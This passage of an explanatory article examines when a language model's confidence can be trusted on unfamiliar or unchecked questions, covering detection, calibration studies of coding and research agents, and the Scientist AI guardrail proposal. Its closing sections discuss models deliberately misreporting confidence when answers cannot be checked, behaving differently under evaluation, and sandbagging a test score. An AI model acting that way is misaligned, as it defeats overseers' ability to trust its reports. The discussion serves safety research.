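In the earlier example of selective answering, answers with 0.85 confidence were right 85% of the time on source questions and 50% of the time on target questions. If $u$ is 0.6, the corrected confidence is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64. Estimating $a_U$ requires labelled answers to unfamiliar questions, and the next kind of unfamiliar question may be harder.

A system can also set a higher threshold for unfamiliar questions. The table applies this to the same example, with 100 source questions, 100 target questions and a limit of 10% wrong answers.

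| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 130 | 28 | 22% |
| 0.9 for all | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| 0.8 if familiar, 0.9 if unfamiliar | 90 | 8 | 9% |
| Same, but the detector misses 20% of unfamiliar questions | 98 | 12 | 12% |

A perfect detector lets the model answer 20 more questions than the strict threshold does while staying within the limit. But if the detector misses one in five unfamiliar questions, the model exceeds the limit.

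The third option is to hand unfamiliar questions to a person, which can waste much of that person's time when few questions are unfamiliar. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of the familiar ones. The person receives 45 + 95 = 140 questions, of which only 32% are unfamiliar. If the system already withholds low-confidence answers, it can reduce the person's work by sending only the flagged questions that it answered with high confidence.

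### Where detection fails

A question can be unfamiliar even when its parts are familiar, as when a doctor asks about two common drugs that patients rarely take together. Averaging can also hide a rare name. If one name appears a million times in the training data and another five times, their average is about 500,000, far above the threshold of 1,000 that Min and colleagues use in their system. Their check on linked names uses the rarest pair instead, but it passes any two names that have appeared near each other, even if the text contained different information about them. It can also raise a false alarm when the training data use another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City".

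False premises can be just as hard to detect. The question "Why did Marie Curie refuse her second Nobel Prize?" contains only familiar names and words, but its premise is false because she accepted the prize. A feature that signals a known name would not detect this error, and might make the model more likely to invent a reason.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, some based on Mahalanobis distance, and included questions about things that don't exist. Across four tasks and three older open models, the link between uncertainty and invented or unsupported content varied widely and was often weak. The scores' ranking also changed substantially between tasks and models, so a score that works on one task needs to be tested again on another.

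Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to detect for general chatbots, because no small reference set can represent training data drawn from much of the web. A few thousand BBC articles can define what is familiar to a model that summarizes BBC news, but a sample of that size from a chatbot's training data would leave out most of the rare subjects. A distribution broad enough to cover them would make almost any question look familiar. Even a full index of the training data would not cover events that happened after the data was collected.

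A company can avoid this problem by using the questions on which it has checked the model's confidence as the reference set.

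## When should a model's confidence be trusted in a new situation?

A reference set of checked questions can contain only questions whose right answers someone knows. Every test of calibration has this limit, which causes a problem for anyone who wants to use a model's confidence where nobody can yet tell whether its answers are right. We can state the problem as an argument:

1. People rely on a model's confidence most when they can't check its answers.
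2. Researchers can measure calibration only on questions whose answers they know or later learn.
3. The questions people can't check may differ from the ones researchers test in ways that affect calibration.
4. Therefore, good measured calibration is not enough by itself to justify trusting a model's confidence on questions people can't check.

A model's confidence may be reliable on new questions, but trusting it there requires a further reason to think that answers given with 90% confidence are still right about 90% of the time.

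### Do people rely on confidence when they can't check?

Someone who can easily look up the right answer has little need for the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite 2025 work by Steyvers and colleagues for the claim that users adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. They also cite two 2024 studies for the claim that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. These findings show that people respond to confidence, but not that they rely on it most when they can't easily check the answer themselves. In that situation, some people will ask an expert or decide not to act.

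Users often see no numerical confidence score and judge a model's confidence from its hedges and tone. Suppose a model writes "probably" when its confidence is 60%, and these answers are right 60% of the time. If users take "probably" to mean 80%, they are overconfident by 20 points even though the model is calibrated.

The premise is strongest for automated systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that language model outputs increasingly go to agents (systems that act on their own) without a person reading them first. Such a system may have only the model's confidence to rely on.

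### Can anyone measure calibration without the answers?

Measuring calibration directly requires knowing the right answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, discusses ways to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. These methods could work even on completely unfamiliar data, because they only have to show that the error rate is high. But they depend on assumptions about the errors, such as a specified form of independence.

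Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with the same accuracy $a$, which is better than chance, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on a share $g = a^2 + (1-a)^2$ of the questions, so

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2g - 1}}{2}.$$

Suppose two models answer two-choice questions with equal, better-than-chance accuracy and make errors independently. If they agree on 68% of the questions, each is right 80% of the time. If a shared misconception then makes both wrong on one question in ten, and they otherwise behave as before, their agreement rises to 71%. An estimate that still assumes independent errors would put their accuracy at 83%, although it has fallen to 72%.

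Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether their coding agents would solve a task. Before work began, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. Agreement was clearly no sign of accuracy, though the 13% figure may be so low because an agreement counted as correct only if all three predictions were right.

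### How different can the unchecked questions be?

Suppose a company can check 70% of the answers that a model gives with 90% confidence, and 90% of the checked answers are right. The company knows nothing about the other 30%, so anywhere from 0 to 100% of those could be right. Overall, between 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% and 63% + 30% = 93% of the answers are right. Checking more answers of the same kind makes the 63% more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

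To say more, the company has to assume something about how the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones. A common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the chance of a right answer to any given question stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* objects that this assumption is strong and can't be tested without the missing answers. If it is false, the system can fail without anyone noticing.

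Questions whose answers people can't check are often harder too, because the subject is obscure or experts disagree about it. Two frontier models were much worse calibrated on local Marathi news than on translated trivia. But a new situation doesn't always worsen calibration, and one Claude model's forecasts were no worse calibrated after its training cutoff than before it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that familiar-looking inputs don't guarantee a familiar relation between inputs and right answers, and that a change in distribution doesn't by itself establish that a system will fail.

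Researchers can partly test whether a model's confidence can be trusted in a new domain by treating a domain with known answers as if it were new. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed such a challenge for speech recognition, in which a system trained on a standard dataset has to stay calibrated on noisy and accented speech. Success on many very different domains would be some reason to trust the model's confidence on the next one, although all the tested domains would be ones where someone can check the answers.

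### What safety proposals ask of confidence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats confident errors under distribution shift as a source of accidents. A cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh materials in a factory might damage an office with them. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody reviews it. The paper's goal is for a system to often perform well on a new distribution and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. This requires less than full calibration, because a system can detect that it is performing badly without estimating whether it is right 20% or 40% of the time. But it has to detect this with few or no labelled examples from the new distribution.

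A 2025 proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), asks for more. It describes "Scientist AI", a system that estimates the probabilities of answers but has no goals of its own. To avoid overconfidence, the system doesn't commit to one explanation of its data $D$. It averages the predictions of many theories $T$:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T),$$

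where $\ell(T)$ is the length of the theory's description in bits. Suppose two theories about a drug fit the data equally well, but one takes an extra bit to describe. The shorter theory gets a weight of 2/3 and the longer one 1/3. If the shorter theory gives a 99% probability that a new combination of drugs is safe and the longer one gives 20%, the average is about 73%. A system that kept only the shorter theory would report 99%.

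Under the proposal, Scientist AI would also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is above a limit. Its estimates would then have to be reliable for unprecedented actions, and underestimates would be more dangerous than overestimates. With a limit of 1%, an estimate of 0.5% would let through an action whose real risk is 5%, while an overestimate would only block a harmless action.

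Averaging helps only if some theory with substantial weight is close to the truth. If both theories about the drug gave 99% and both were wrong, the average would also be 99%. According to the proposal, a trained network would only approximate the right averages, and researchers had so far tried the relevant methods only on short theories about narrow domains.

### Agents that predict their own success

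Long tasks are a practical case of the problem, because an agent makes many decisions before anyone can check the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure, and they chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected profit is $2p - 1$ dollars. A model that estimates $p$ at 0.7 when it is 0.4 expects to gain 40 cents but loses 20 cents on average.

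After each contract it accepted, each model learned whether it had succeeded. All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for their confidence after every step of 499 software repair tasks. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

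Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repair tasks and had a separate copy of each model judge the work. The table compares the judges' predictions with the results. In the last column, the judge had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Predicted after the work (%) | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
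| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the judges rank successes above failures, although the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Looking for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so looking for bugs seems to have made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

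Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence as the work progressed, unlike the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested. Its average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate. The models may have differed because Opus was judging unfinished work it hadn't produced, while the Sonnet models were rating their own.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that took up to 80 searches and page visits. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. No confidence signal in the study had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. At the end, verbalized confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but its ECE was still 0.34. The researchers attribute the weak early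 signal partly to changes of direction, since an agent may be confident in a line of search that it later abandons.

GPT-5.1 agents were also overconfident on all five benchmarks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Many of the tasks in these studies are hard, so we would expect some overconfidence even if they were familiar. The studies also don't cover the newest frontier agents.

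### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model reports, although those reports cover dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. The earlier GPT-4 technical report did document how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks already include correct answers, so developers would only have to record the model's confidence as well.

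One overall score would still be a poor guide to calibration in new domains. If a model has an ECE of 0.02 in nine domains and 0.32 in a tenth, the average is only 0.05. Separate results for each domain would be more useful, especially for domains that the developer did not use to fit the model's confidence.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that human experts are miscalibrated too. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated, though a small fraction are quite well calibrated. If a doctor is right 70% of the time when she is 90% sure, and a model is right 80% of the time at the same confidence, the model's confidence deserves more trust even though both are overconfident. But this comparison also requires knowing the right answers, so it can't show which is more reliable on questions nobody can check.

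People who rely on the same model can also all make the same error at once. If 1,000 doctors each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging the same kind of case, about 50 will get it wrong. If they all follow one model with a 5% chance of misjudging it, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong.

Even when a model's confidence ranks its answers well, people who review only the least confident answers can miss many failures. In the study of research agents, about 62% of attempts failed. Flagging every finished attempt with confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. Based on these averages, a reviewer would receive about 54 of every 100 attempts. The failure rate among the rest would be much lower than the 62% for all attempts, but still about a third.

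Ranking also can't help if the reviewer is no better than the model at recognizing a right answer. Review has to come before an irreversible action, when the model's confidence may be much less informative than at the end, depending on the task. On command-line tasks, where early actions constrain later ones, Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point.

A third reply is that a company can collect outcomes as people use a model and keep correcting its confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent's stated confidence on the outcomes of its own attempts at simulated household tasks. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. Ranking improved less, as AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10 in the first three steps. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence distinguished the tasks it was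 likely to fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

A simulation allows many attempts at the same task and shows immediately whether each one succeeded. Outside a simulation, continual correction is difficult when failures are rare. After $n$ cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing at that confidence level that failures happen less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 cases without a failure, all under the same conditions.

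Outcomes can also arrive too late to correct a model's confidence. If they take two years and the developer replaces the model every six months, each correction is based on a model four versions old. If a mistake causes an irreversible accident, the correction comes only after the accident has happened.

Even a correction fitted to many outcomes may work only on tasks of similar difficulty, as researchers found when they applied corrections from one question set to another. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling lowered GPT's ECE to 0.01, but GPT's estimates were weak at ranking tasks by their chance of success, so the correction probably moved nearly all of them close to the 35% success rate.

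### Honest mistakes and misreported confidence

Overconfidence can arise in two ways. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on some group of answers, $q$ its internal estimate of that accuracy, and $r$ the confidence it states. Then

$$r - a = (r - q) + (q - a).$$

Suppose a model states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. If its internal estimate is also 90%, the model is reporting a wrong estimate accurately. If its internal estimate is 60%, the model is misreporting a correct one. An ordinary calibration test can't distinguish these cases because the calibration error is 30 points in both.

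*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction to develop the Scientist AI proposal. The paper calls a predictor honest if, among other things, its answers don't depend on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data or poor starting assumptions, and the paper's safety argument does not cover harm from such mistakes. Such a predictor could therefore be badly overconfident in an unfamiliar domain.

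A model can misreport its confidence unintentionally. In the study of news forecasts, a probe had half the ECE of verbalized confidence, perhaps because training had not taught the model to express what its activations contained. Barkan and colleagues found some evidence against a large gap between internal and stated confidence in their models. The models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so the same estimates seem to have guided their actions.

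The argument about unchecked questions would be much stronger if a model deliberately misreported its confidence. It could state its real confidence when people can check the answer and a false one when they can't. Tests on checked questions would not reveal this, and a correction fitted on those questions would not remove it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, although this evidence isn't about stated confidence.

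Poor self-knowledge would make some deception harder. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model that tries to hide its ability by aiming for a low test score. Suppose it can answer 60% of the questions but expects to get 90% right. If it aims for 45% by deliberately failing half the questions, it will score only 30%, which might make the deception easier to notice.

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent deliberate misreporting by training the predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors would do this and that training would not favour them. Their proof depends on assumptions about training, and they describe what the data must look like but don't give a complete method for producing it. If the method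 worked, the model would state the probability it computes, but that probability could still be wrong.
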